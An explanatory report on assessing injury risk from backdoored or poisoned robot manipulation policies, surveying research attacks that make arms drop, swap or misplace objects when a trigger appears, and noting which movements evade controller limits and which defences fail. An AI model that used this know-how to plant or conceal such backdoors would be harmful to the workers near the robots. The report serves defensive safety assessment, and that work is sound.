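# Assessing physical harm from compromised robot manipulation policies

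## Background: learned robot manipulation, shared workspaces and compromise

A manipulation policy is a learned model that turns a robot's sensor readings, usually camera images and joint positions, into movements of an arm and gripper. Many policies also take an instruction in words. Factories have used robot arms for decades, but engineers programmed the older ones step by step, and a fence usually kept people away. A learned policy gets its movements from examples instead, so the same arm can handle parts that lie in a different place each time, which makes it attractive for work near people. However, nobody has written down everything the arm will do or can determine it by inspecting the model.

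An attacker can exploit that gap. Secretly altering a manipulation policy can lead to a physical injury, such as a crushed hand, rather than the altered text that a compromised chatbot would produce.

### Types of policy and where they work

The simpler policies learn from demonstrations alone. A person steers the arm through a task many times, a computer records each demonstration, and a model learns to reproduce the movements. ACT and Diffusion Policy are two well-known designs of this type. The datasets used in *State Backdoor* (2026) contain a hundred demonstrations per task, each with a 30-second video, a sentence such as "put the block into the red bin" and the state of the arm at every time step.

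A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as OpenVLA or π0, starts from a model already trained on images and text, so it can connect the words "red bin" to a red bin that appeared in no demonstration. Developers train VLAs on demonstrations from many robots, then adapt them to a particular arm with a small extra set. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that adapting one of Google DeepMind's models to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples.

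Factories have only recently begun using learned manipulation policies, mostly for narrow tasks. In November 2026 DeepMind announced that Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, running the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5, had sorted metal brackets into trays on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany. DeepMind calls the work a pilot, and the success rate was 96%, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that a Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts over eleven months and did nothing else. The start-up Skild AI is putting a general model into robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston and has agreements with the arm makers ABB Robotics and Universal Robots, according to The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy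 robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*. In June Autonomique (2026) announced that its two-armed robot was moving from a paid pilot towards a live line at a car-parts supplier.

Homes are further behind. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials at tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes healthcare as another growing market. It is harder to say how much of this work happens within reach of people. Centrum.cz lists safe work beside people without barriers among the questions that carmakers have not settled, so an assessment made now partly concerns workplaces that do not exist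 yet.

An invented workplace with fixed values helps illustrate the quantities. An arm with 20 kg of moving mass picks up 2 kg metal parts and hands them to a worker across a bench, moving at up to 1.0 m/s. The safety system needs 0.1 s to react to a problem, and the arm then needs 0.3 s to stop. At full speed, the arm travels 10 cm before braking begins and, if it slows evenly, another 15 cm before it stops. The space above the bench is a shared workspace, meaning the worker can be in it while the robot is working.

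### The control chain

Between the task and the movement of that arm lie up to four stages, with safety functions running beside them.

The first stage, which many robots lack, is a planner, a general vision-language model that breaks a job such as "empty this crate" into short instructions. A planner takes a lot of compute, so it acts far less often than the policy, and each instruction covers many of the policy's decisions, as *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes. In DeepMind's system, the planner also tracks progress until the job is done and, according to Parada, can stop the robot if someone comes too close. The planner and the policy can come from different suppliers. For example, the planner that Hansen and Xu present in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* can send its instructions to any VLA.

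Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, report that the policy usually runs at 5 to 50 Hz, meaning it outputs 5 to 50 target positions a second. One pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 ms, which is too slow to compute each target from a fresh image. Most VLAs therefore produce a chunk, a run of targets covering the next 0.5 to 2 s, and the arm carries it out while the policy prepares the next one. New images do not affect the policy's commands during the part of the chunk that the arm executes. On the bench, the arm travels a metre during a one-second chunk at full speed, and the chunk does not change if a worker reaches in halfway through. Faster models come closer to computing each target from a fresh image. *IMLE-VLA* (2026) measured 15 passes a second for the standard version of π0.5, a successor to π0, and 55 for a redesigned version.

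The policy often runs on a different machine from the arm. *FASTER* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a server computes chunks and a client at the robot executes them. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the server for Gemini Robotics 2.5 is in the cloud. This adds delay and places the model outside the factory's control.

The motion controller then fills in the path between targets. On the UR3 arm in *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy issued 25 targets a second and the arm expected 125, so the software divided each 40 ms step into five. Below the motion controller, a position loop running at up to 1,000 Hz compares each joint's position with its target and converts the error into torque, and a still faster loop sets the current in the motors. The conversion to torque matters for injury because a plain position loop responds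 to a hand in the way as it would to a stiff hinge. The further the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pushes, until something gives way or a limit stops it. Some arms have force sensing or springs that soften this. Zhang and Deng note that a few policies also output a force or a stiffness along with the position. Those policies help determine how hard the arm presses as well as where it goes.

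The stages differ in what they can override. The planner can replace the instruction, but it does not control the joints. The policy can command any movement, including one unrelated to the instruction, because no later stage checks the movement against the instruction. The controller checks only whether commands stay within physical limits. As Zhang and colleagues explain, industrial arms enforce limits on position, speed, acceleration, torque and contact force, and a command that breaks one is clipped or rejected, or triggers a protective stop.

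A safety function is a monitored limit or stop, for instance on speed, that overrides whatever the policy commands. Engineers grade it by performance level (PL), from a to e, where e fails dangerously least often. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires PL d for any robot that exceeds 10 kg, 50 N or 250 mm/s, and only PL b for robots within all three limits, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The bench arm moves at four times the speed limit, so it needs PL d. An assessor cannot count on a stop called by the planner when the planner itself may be the altered part, because that stop depends on a learned model recognising a person.

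### What counts as a compromise

A compromised policy is one whose behaviour someone has deliberately changed. The change can enter at three points.

The earliest point at which a policy can be compromised is its training data. Companies often train on demonstrations that other people collected, and training copies whatever the demonstrations contain, without checking whether a recorded movement makes sense for the task. After training, someone can alter the weights, the numbers that training produces, either in a pretrained model that a company downloads or in an update on its way to the robot. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, treat datasets, training servers and update channels as a separate layer of the robot system because they connect whole fleets to shared models, which means that one altered model can reach every robot that uses it.

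The third point of entry is the planner. The policy's weights may be sound, but the arm does harm because it carries out a harmful instruction from the planner. The effect on the worker at the bench is the same as if the policy itself were compromised, so the assessment covers this case too.

Researchers worry most about backdoors, hidden changes that leave normal behaviour intact but produce other behaviour when a trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a word or a particular position of the arm. In one recording in *TMT* (2026), the arm was told to put a carrot in a pot but, with an eggplant in view, picked up a knife.

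Three other problems can look like a backdoor to someone watching the robot. One is an adversarial input, a manipulated image or instruction that misleads an unaltered policy. A familiar example is a "jailbreak", an instruction worded to get around a model's rules. An adversarial input can also be an object on the bench, so distinguishing it from a backdoor trigger requires showing the same scene to a clean copy of the policy. The clean copy won't show a backdoor's effect but should still show an adversarial input's.

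An attacker who breaks into the controller changes what happens to the policy's commands without altering the policy itself. Feng and colleagues treat compromised control software and false sensor signals as separate attacks. The distinction between controller and policy attacks matters in practice because an intruder in the controller may be able to raise the arm's limits, whereas an altered policy has to work within them.

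Accidental failures are far more common than attacks. The Mercedes-Benz pilot's 96% success rate leaves four failures in a hundred, and nothing suggests that these were deliberate. Accidental failures happen where the policy is weak, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger that coincides with a person's hand being in the way.

Engineers have traditionally treated random faults as a matter of safety and deliberate acts as a matter of security. Feng and colleagues argue that the two converge in robots, since a false sensor reading can cause the same collision whether an attacker or a stray reflection produced it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) keep the traditional division in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, excluding data poisoning and other attacks from their survey as security matters. That is reasonable for a literature review but works less well in lab testing. Machine safety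 methods still apply to the severity of an injury, because a given blow does the same harm whatever anyone intended. But the likelihood of injury does depend on intent, so failure rates from normal operation are of little use in estimating it.

### Why ordinary tests can miss it

Before a robot goes into service, the buyer normally runs it on its task and counts the successes. A backdoored policy can do well on this test because the trigger is absent. If a trigger appears by chance in a fraction *p* of runs, the probability that it appears in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a trigger that appears in one run in a thousand, a test of one hundred runs misses it about 90% of the time. If the attacker chooses as the trigger an object that never appears in the test area, the test always misses it.

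Some changes to a policy can go unnoticed even though they need no trigger. A policy with a true success rate of 96% will fail about four times in a hundred runs, give or take two, so one extra failure is indistinguishable from normal variation. Success rates also don't measure the path the arm took. Kim and colleagues warn that unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that complete the task. For example, the arm may deliver the part to the worker's hand every time but pass close to the worker's face on some runs.

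The controller's limits do not catch every harmful movement either. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can drop a workpiece or insert a battery the wrong way round with entirely valid movements. If such a movement hurts someone, it is harm within limits. For example, a robot can release a 2 kg part over someone's foot without exceeding any speed, force or position limit. Verifying that the file on the robot is the one the supplier shipped also helps little, because if the supplier trained on altered demonstrations, the genuine file is compromised. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, rightly say that new weights need validation before release, but validation on the normal task can still miss the compromise.

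### Hazard, harm and risk

Machine safety distinguishes between hazard, harm and risk. A hazard is a potential source of injury or damage, harm is the injury or damage itself, and risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. On the bench, the moving arm and the metal part are hazards, a broken finger is a harm, and the risk depends on how bad the break would be and how likely it is. A compromised policy changes how likely the existing hazards are to hurt someone, and sometimes adds a new one, such as the knife.

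ISO 10218 now leaves the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. Its 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on a risk assessment of the whole application, not just the robot. An arm that is harmless when passing foam blocks may injure someone when passing sharp-edged castings. The new term suits the analysis of compromised policies because an attacker can turn one application into another without touching the hardware.

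The same edition is the first to require a cyber threat assessment, with measures such as user authentication where a threat could affect safety. Those measures keep intruders out but do less against a compromised policy that the owner installed in good faith. The standard also excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that deal with the public, so an assessor in a hospital or a home has to start from other rules.

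For each setting, the assessor first identifies what an altered policy could make the arm do and which injuries could result. The assessor then estimates how severe each injury would be and how likely it would be if someone intended it, and combines the two estimates into a rating. This rating guides the choice of protections that work regardless of what the policy commands. The next steps are testing for hidden changes, monitoring during use, and deciding who must act if someone suspects a compromise.

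## Establish what an altered policy can make a robot do

The assessor's first task is to find out which movements a backdoor can produce. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of attacks on VLAs, sorts the effects by how the altered behaviour unfolds. The arm may go astray, drift off course over time, or carry out a task the attacker chose. For physical harm, sorting them by what happens to the arm and whatever it is holding is more useful. An arm that goes astray can hit someone, and a gripper that opens early can drop a part on someone's foot, regardless of how much control the attacker has.

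Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. Researchers alter a policy, run it with and without the trigger, and report an attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. Some studies count any failed task as a success, while others require the arm to finish a particular job. The second standard is much harder to meet, so a rate of 58% under it may represent more control than 98% under the first.

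### Stopping or wandering off

The easiest effect to produce is failure at the task. Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025), in *BadVLA*, altered OpenVLA so that a trigger sent the arm off course. The policy completed 93% to 100% of its simulated tasks without the trigger and 0% to 5% with it. The success rate of SpatialVLA, another VLA, fell from 70% to zero on three simpler tasks.

In the recorded paths, the arm starts out normally, then small errors add up until it misses the object. Because the change is gradual, a limit on acceleration would probably not catch it. The results don't cover how severe the consequences could be or how hard the arm struck anything on the way.

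*State Backdoor* reports failures on a physical arm, the six-jointed SO101. The attack worked about nine times in ten across five tasks and five types of policy. The goal was again to make the task fail, so a run counted as a successful attack whether the arm missed the bin or dropped the object halfway. The paper mentions excessive force and unpredictable movement towards people as possible consequences, but the attack was not designed to cause either.

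There is less evidence that an altered policy can make an arm stop. Most of it comes from adversarial inputs, which leave the policy unaltered. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three VLAs. Manipulated images kept the simulated arm motionless in 60% to 95% of trials, depending on the model. The study also tested a different adversarial input on a physical Franka, a seven-jointed arm common in laboratories. The arm failed its task in 42.5% of trials, and one of the published pictures shows that it has come down on a rubbish bin. That picture is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a dangerous collision, and the attack did not require a compromised policy.

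Stopping is usually harmless, but an arm under position control holds its place when the policy stops sending new targets. If the arm is pressing a person's hand against the bench at that moment, the hand stays trapped until a force limit triggers a release or someone frees it.

### Taking the wrong object or putting it in the wrong place

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can make a robot carry out a different task, not just fail at the assigned one. The attack, GoBA, made the arm pick up a box labelled as toxic and put it down on the right-hand side of the table instead of following its instruction. In simulation, π0 completed this task in 97.0% of triggered trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%. Without the trigger, both performed about as well as unaltered policies.

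The gap between the two models is smaller than it looks. In roughly another 37% of trials, OpenVLA reached for the box but didn't grasp it, or picked it up but didn't put it in the chosen place. These trials are failures for an attacker, but an assessor should count them, because a heavy object that slips out of a half-closed gripper may be more dangerous than one that is set down safely in the wrong place.

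The researchers also tested the two errors separately on OpenVLA. The arm put the wrong object in the correct basket in 60.1% of trials, and the correct object in the wrong place in 49.3%. In almost 30% of the wrong-place trials, the arm touched nothing, so this attack often just stopped the robot from moving any object. They also tried several other objects, including a knife, the one that matters most in a home.

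An altered policy can make an arm pick up the wrong object, and the danger depends on what the arm can reach. The invented arm on the bench is supposed to hand over finished 2 kg parts. If a bin of unfinished parts with sharp edges is beside it, an altered policy could make it hand over one of those instead, at the normal speed and in the normal position. An assessor should therefore list everything within reach that the gripper can lift, including objects the task doesn't use.

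### Releasing an object too early

An attacker may need to change only one action within a task. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered OpenVLA so that it picked up an object as usual, then opened the gripper in mid-air when the trigger appeared. With a visual trigger, this worked in 98.7% to 99.8% of simulated trials. Without the trigger, the policy kept at least 98.5% of the unaltered policy's success rate. The attack also worked on a set of tasks that the altered demonstrations had not covered, where the gripper opened in 96% of the trials in which the robot lifted the object.

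The reported delay between trigger and release is 7 to 9 ms, measured on the simulator's clock, which doesn't include the time the model takes to compute. On a physical robot, computing time and any unfinished action chunk would add to the delay. At 1.0 m/s, half a second of uncertainty in the delay makes the release point uncertain by half a metre, so an attacker would have much less control over where the object falls than in the simulation.

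On a physical Franka arm running π0-fast, a variant of π0, the rate fell to 20% over 200 trials. Xu and colleagues link the drop to the camera's changing view of the trigger as the arm moves. *AttackVLA* also reports a 20% rate for early release. The laboratory, arm and tasks match, so this is probably the same experiment, and an assessor should count it once.

A 20% rate still matters if the trigger stays in view. If each handover has an independent 20% chance of early release, the probability of at least one early release in ten handovers is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

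Stopping the arm does little once the gripper has opened. Suppose the bench arm releases a part 0.9 m above the floor while moving sideways at full speed. The part takes 0.43 s to fall and lands 43 cm sideways from where it was released. Even if the safety system detected the release immediately, the arm would take 0.4 s to stop, and by then the part would have fallen 78 cm.

### Following a movement the attacker chose

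The most demanding attacks make the arm carry out a whole sequence of movements. Li and colleagues developed one called BackdoorVLA and counted a trial as a success only if the arm reproduced the chosen sequence. In simulation, the attack succeeded in 75% of trials with OpenVLA and 52% with SpatialVLA. For π0-fast, the paper reports 48% in its main results and 43% elsewhere, and only the higher figure fits the overall average of 58.4%. The success rates behind these averages range from 100% on one set of tasks to 10% on another.

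The next experiment tested two altered policies on the physical Franka arm. When triggered, one was meant to put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish bin and the other to put it on a plate. On average, the arm did what the attacker wanted in 50% of triggered trials. It succeeded at its ordinary work in only 60% of trials without the trigger.

That 60% makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers give no figure for an unaltered policy on the same arm, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the alteration. A buyer would also be unlikely to accept a robot that fails four times in ten. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that an altered policy can only be as skilful as the model underneath. A better model should do its ordinary work more reliably, and probably the attacker's work too.

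Later results support this. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered only 1% of the demonstrations and made four VLAs complete the attacker's chosen task in an average of 78.2% of simulated trials. The GoBA and BackdoorVLA attacks each averaged less than 20% with the same 1% limit. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, which a short acceptance test could easily miss. Hijacking worked less often on longer tasks, at rates between 64% and 71%. The team also reports hijacking a physical robot.

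The 1% figure makes the attack look easier than it is, because the attacker in this experiment also controlled the training. That takes more access than contributing a few demonstrations to a shared dataset. GoBA needs access only to the demonstrations, but it reached 97.0% on π0 by altering a larger share of them. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the data an outsider could change and whether an outsider could control the training.

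### The experiment on two industrial arms

Most of the physical tests used laboratory arms, but Zhang and colleagues used two commercial industrial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. They gave each arm two tasks. In colour sorting, the arm put a grey screw in the left container and a black screw in the right one. In machinery boxing, it cleared items from a table and placed them on a tray according to colour. They altered five demonstration episodes, a tenth of the total, and trained an ACT policy on the altered and unaltered episodes together. They then ran each combination ten times with the trigger and ten times without.

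| Arm and task | Ordinary task succeeded, no trigger | Attack succeeded, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, colour sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, machinery boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, colour sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, machinery boxing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Altogether, 37 of 40 ordinary runs succeeded and 36 of 40 triggered runs did what the attacker wanted. The researchers conclude that the alteration did not reduce ordinary performance. That is plausible, but they give no results for a policy trained on clean demonstrations, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

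It is also not entirely clear what the attacked robot did. The text describes the arm reaching for the wrong target in the sorting task and putting an object in the wrong place in the boxing task, but the pictures show it dropping the black screw and a blue roll of solder wire while lifting them. This difference matters for an injury assessment because a screw in the wrong container may spoil a product, whereas a heavy object dropped during a lift can hurt someone immediately.

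Zhang and colleagues also tested two defences on the sorting task, running each setting five times with the trigger present. One defence was to retrain the altered policy on clean data. The attack still worked in four of five runs after each of the two smaller amounts of retraining, and in three of five after the largest. The robot did not complete its proper task in any of these fifteen runs, including the four in which the attack failed.

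The other defence uses software to find suspicious regions in the camera image and remove them before the image reaches the policy. The published table lists one successful attack in five runs and five successes at the ordinary task in five runs, which add up to six. Perhaps the arm dropped a screw in one run and then recovered, or the two counts come from separate sets of runs, or one of them is a misprint. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, an assessor should assume that cleaning the images let one attack in five through.

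The evidence that cleaning restores ordinary work is stronger than the evidence that it stops attacks. The robot succeeded at ordinary work in all five runs after cleaning and in none of fifteen after retraining, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Attacks succeeded in one of five runs after cleaning and four of five after retraining. If the two defences were equally effective, a gap at least that large in favour of cleaning would appear about one time in ten.

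Cleaning took little time. On a desktop graphics card, the robot completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without. On a small computer of the kind factories install beside a machine, it completed 29 instead of 32. But the method covers only visual triggers, so it can't show that a policy is free of backdoors.

The poor result for retraining agrees with *BadVLA*. When Zhou, Tie and colleagues retrained their altered policy for other sets of tasks, its ordinary performance recovered, but the attack success rate remained between 71% and 100%. Adapting a downloaded model to a company's own robot arm may therefore leave a backdoor in place. In *AttackVLA*, adding a protective instruction to the user's request reduced the attack's success to zero, but also reduced success at ordinary tasks to zero.

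### Harm within limits

The FANUC and xArm experiment matters most because it implies that a robot can cause harm while staying within its limits. An attack that relies on a movement the controller would reject is likely to fail, so Zhang and colleagues chose behaviour, such as dropping a part, that can respect every joint, torque and force limit. They did not test their other example, the reversed battery.

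Limits on the arm's movement and force don't stop an altered policy from opening the gripper at a dangerous moment. The bench arm opens its gripper at the end of every handover, so the command has to be allowed. The same command is dangerous when the gripper is holding a part above someone's foot, but the limits don't take into account what is underneath. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the general point that identical actions can have very different consequences in different physical states, and conclude that checking an action once, before the robot carries it out, is not enough.

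The same applies to sequences of actions. Setting a part down near the edge of the bench and brushing past it on the next cycle are each permitted, but together they can push the part onto someone. Some harm may happen away from the robot, since a battery installed backwards can overheat after the product has reached a customer.

Speed and force limits still reduce the harm from contact with the arm itself. An arm whose safety function holds it to 250 mm/s cannot hit someone at 1.0 m/s, whatever the policy commands, and a reliable force limit restricts how hard the arm can press. These limits protect much less against a falling part or a dangerous object in the wrong place. For each possible injury, the assessor should count the limits as protection only if the movement that causes it would have to break one of them.

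Zhang and colleagues also say that such attacks bypass conventional safety filters, which are programs that correct a robot's commands to keep it out of forbidden states, but they did not report running one. Their experiment shows that the controllers of two commercial arms allowed the movements. The claim about filters is a reasonable inference, because the movements would not violate joint, torque or collision limits, and a filter that enforces only those would not correct them. A filter that also used information about where people's feet were, or when the gripper was supposed to open, might do better.

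### How far the evidence reaches

With only ten runs per setting, nine successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to nearly 100% for the true success rate. Combining all 40 triggered runs narrows the interval to about 76% to 97%, but only if the two arms and two tasks are similar enough to combine. The defence results are weaker still, because one attack in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 72%. These results show that the attack can work on industrial hardware, but they are too imprecise to use as a probability in a risk calculation.

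Simulated rates don't reliably predict physical ones. The rate of early release fell from about 99% in simulation to 20% in the physical test, although that test also used a different model. BackdoorVLA's rate on π0-fast hardly changed, at 48% in simulation and 50% on the arm. An assessor who has only a simulated result should treat the behaviour as possible and its physical rate as unknown.

Li and colleagues point out that policies also fail without an attacker, so when an attack aims only for failure, a failed trial may have nothing to do with the trigger. If an unaltered policy fails 40% of the time on a physical arm, an attack that appears to succeed in 42.5% of trials may have done almost nothing. Tests of such attacks therefore need to include an unaltered policy, run in the same scene for the same number of trials. This is less of a problem when the arm picks up an object nobody asked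 for, since that rarely happens by accident.

The scenes are also simpler than a workplace. They typically have one arm, a few objects and a trigger that the researchers placed. In a factory, people block the camera's view and objects move between shifts. These conditions could make a backdoor less reliable, but if the trigger is an ordinary object, they could also set it off by accident.

All of these attackers had access that an outsider would have to obtain. In some experiments they could change only the demonstrations, and in others they also controlled the training. An attacker could plausibly get this access if a company uses other people's data or hires someone else to train its model. This is less likely if the company records its own demonstrations and controls who can edit them, although an employee could still alter them.

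The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies shows that an altered policy can make an arm strike a person deliberately. The targets in the experiments are screws, solder wire, boxes and food, and none of the studies reports the force of a contact with a person.

Altered demonstrations could teach a policy to reach for the place where a worker usually rests a hand, which should be no harder than teaching it to put a box on the right-hand side of a table. Following a moving person would be harder, because the policy would have to track the person and respond quickly, and a robot that executes one-second chunks of actions does this badly. Any safety function that slows the arm when someone approaches would also still apply.

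An assessor can therefore treat it as demonstrated that an altered policy can make a robot drop, swap or misplace objects. It is plausible that an altered policy could make a robot strike a place where someone is likely to be, but making it pursue a moving person remains speculative with current policies. The tests in *TMT* suggest that some of these behaviours may also be detectable while the robot works.

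### Injuries on record

None of these studies documents an injury caused by a compromised policy or reports that anyone found a deliberately altered policy in a robot at work. The researchers themselves altered the policies used in the experiments. Ma and colleagues mention robot arms that nearly injured people after misinterpreting instructions such as "move quickly", but they do not identify a particular case, and nothing suggests that tampering caused the misinterpretation.

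A lack of known injuries from compromised policies is weak evidence that the risk is low. Learned policies are so new to workplaces that there have been few opportunities for such an injury. One could also go unrecognised. If a robot drops a part on someone's foot, an investigator will probably check the gripper, the air supply and the part itself. Unless someone also compares the policy with a clean copy in the same scene, a backdoor would look like an ordinary failed grasp.

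## List the possible harms in a factory

To list the hazards, the assessor writes down each step of the robot's task. For each step, the assessor asks what would happen if an attacker made the robot do it wrongly, and records who would be exposed, to what, and whether those people would notice in time.

### Going through the steps

*Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes an existing method for listing hazards, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply guide words such as "too much" and "too late" to each function of a machine. For a handover, "too early" means the gripper opens before the worker has hold of the part. Analysts also need "wrong object" and "wrong place" for a learned policy, because it chooses its own targets.

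Another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), models the machine as a controlled process and looks for commands that are unsafe in a given situation. It is better at finding accidents in which nothing breaks, including harm within limits. Both methods have versions with added prompts for security. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that the quality of the results depends on the analyst, which is a reason to have someone who does the job every day help write the list.

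They also describe the cause of an accident as a hazard in the machine combined with a condition around it, such as an arm and a worker heading for the same spot. An analyst who considers only random faults may drop a combination that needs an unlikely coincidence, such as a gripper failing during the half second when a foot is underneath. But a backdoor's trigger can make the two happen together, so the assessor should keep such combinations on the list and estimate their likelihood later.

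Existing factory hazard lists may not help much. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) examined assessments of three robot jobs at large Korean electronics manufacturers. Together, the assessments listed 70 hazards, 46 of them mechanical. None of the assessments covered cybersecurity or the worker's own behaviour, although in two of the jobs people worked within 2 m of the robot without a barrier.

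### The bench example

The table applies the method to the arm that hands parts across the bench.

| Step | Done wrongly on purpose | Who is exposed, and to what | Noticed in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a part | Takes an unfinished part with sharp edges | Worker's hands: cuts | Only if the worker looks before gripping |
| Carry it across | Leaves its usual path | Worker's head, chest or arms: impact | Unlikely, as the arm covers 40 cm in 0.4 s |
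| Carry it across | Opens the gripper while moving | Worker's feet or forearms: a falling or thrown part | No |
| Offer it | Keeps moving past the handover point | Worker's hand: clamping against the bench | Yes, but the worker may be unable to pull free |
| Let go | Releases before the worker has a grip | Worker's feet: a falling part | Rarely |
| Return | Pushes a part off the edge of the bench | Worker or passer-by: a falling part | Only by someone looking at that edge |
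| Whole cycle | Supplies a part of the wrong type that looks right | User of the finished product: later failure | No |

The last column depends on warnings as well as on what people can see. Karachristou and Clark's guide to finding security threats in robot cells, *Impact of security on safety*, includes attackers who suppress alarms. An alarm should therefore count only if the attacker who altered the policy could not also have silenced it.

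### Tools and hot parts

The object or tool a robot holds is often more dangerous than the robot itself. Karachristou and Clark describe a welding cell where an operator puts a metal part on a loading station, and the robot carries it to the welder and brings it back. If the robot returns early, it could press a hot part against the operator's hand. It could also leave a part on the station before it has cooled, and steel can burn skin without looking hot.

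The guide starts from the cell's components and the ways into them, using a checklist called STRIDE that covers threats such as false identities and tampering. An assessor can use this to find routes for an attacker, such as a stolen login or an unprotected USB port. It isn't designed to work out what the arm might then do to someone's hands, so the assessor also needs a list of possible physical harms.

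### What accident records add

Ordinary accidents show how robots injure people and what the people were doing at the time. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) draws on a national register of workplace deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) uses severe injuries reported to the US safety regulator. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) includes many minor injuries. Lee and colleagues compiled accidents in South Korea.

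| Records | Years | Cases | Main events or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne: US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 25 people caught in running machinery, 5 struck by an object or equipment |
| Lee and colleagues: Korean accidents | 2009–2019 | 369 | 191 people caught or crushed, 134 in collisions |
| Sanders and colleagues: US severe-injury accidents | 2015–2022 | 77 | Stationary robots (54 accidents): mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso |
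| Suresh and colleagues: Ohio claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | Mainly open wounds and bruises; 85% of claims involved at most seven days off work |

The records differ partly because each has its own threshold for including a case. Amputations are a main result of the severe US accidents, but the Ohio claims included fewer than five, so the researchers grouped them with other rare diagnoses. The Ohio claims are a better guide to the usual injury, while the other records better show how severe an injury can be.

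Hands and fingers accounted for 31% of the Korean cases, the head and face for 24%, and the neck, shoulders and chest for 22%. The clamping row in the bench table lists only a hand, but it should also include the head, because a worker who leans over the bench to look for a dropped part puts their head in the same place.

Many of the victims were dealing with an interruption. Of the 41 US deaths, 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the maintenance in 17 of those deaths, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In South Korea, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, typically when someone removed debris without stopping the robot properly or went to check the products.

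The Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a list of workplace deaths in one Japanese prefecture, includes the death of an agency worker on a welding line. In June 2025 the worker leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding fixture to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker against the fixture, and the worker died in January 2026.

A compromised policy that makes an arm stop or keep dropping parts may not hurt anyone directly, but it brings people within reach of the arm to fix the problem, and an arm that has only paused can start again. The bench list should therefore include rows for clearing a jam, cleaning the camera and retrieving a dropped part, each with the power on and with it off.

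A robot can also kill someone with its normal movements. In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of peppers at a South Korean distribution centre pushed a man against a conveyor belt, fatally crushing his face and chest. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the robot had apparently failed to distinguish him from a box. According to Quartz's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death*, police thought human error was a more likely cause than a fault in the machine. Either way, a strong arm can crush a person against a fixed surface if they are where a box should be, even if the robot's policy was not trained to attack people.

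### Injuries in collaborative work

There is less reliable information about robots that work alongside people. Suresh and colleagues classified 75.7% of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but they inferred this from accident descriptions of one to three sentences, and their category covers applications such as assembly, welding and material handling. Many of the claims also predate the 2016 guidance on collaborative robots, and at least 14% involved a robot in a cage. The figure probably shows that most of the injured people were working with a robot at the time. It is weak evidence of how dangerous modern collaborative arms are.

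The number of claims fell by 51% over the twenty years. The researchers suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they didn't have reliable employee numbers. The claims also leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

### What accidents can't show about attacks

Accident records show which injuries robots cause and where people put their bodies when something goes wrong, so an assessor can use them to find tasks and body parts that a hazard list leaves out.

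Accident records, like failure rates from normal operation, are poor evidence of how often an attack would hurt someone, because an attacker can choose the moment. They also can't rule out an injury that hasn't happened yet. Only 12 of the 369 Korean accidents involved a flying object, such as a tool or robot part that had come loose. That figure reflects how rarely objects come loose by accident, but an altered policy can open the gripper whenever its trigger appears.

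### Trust in a familiar robot

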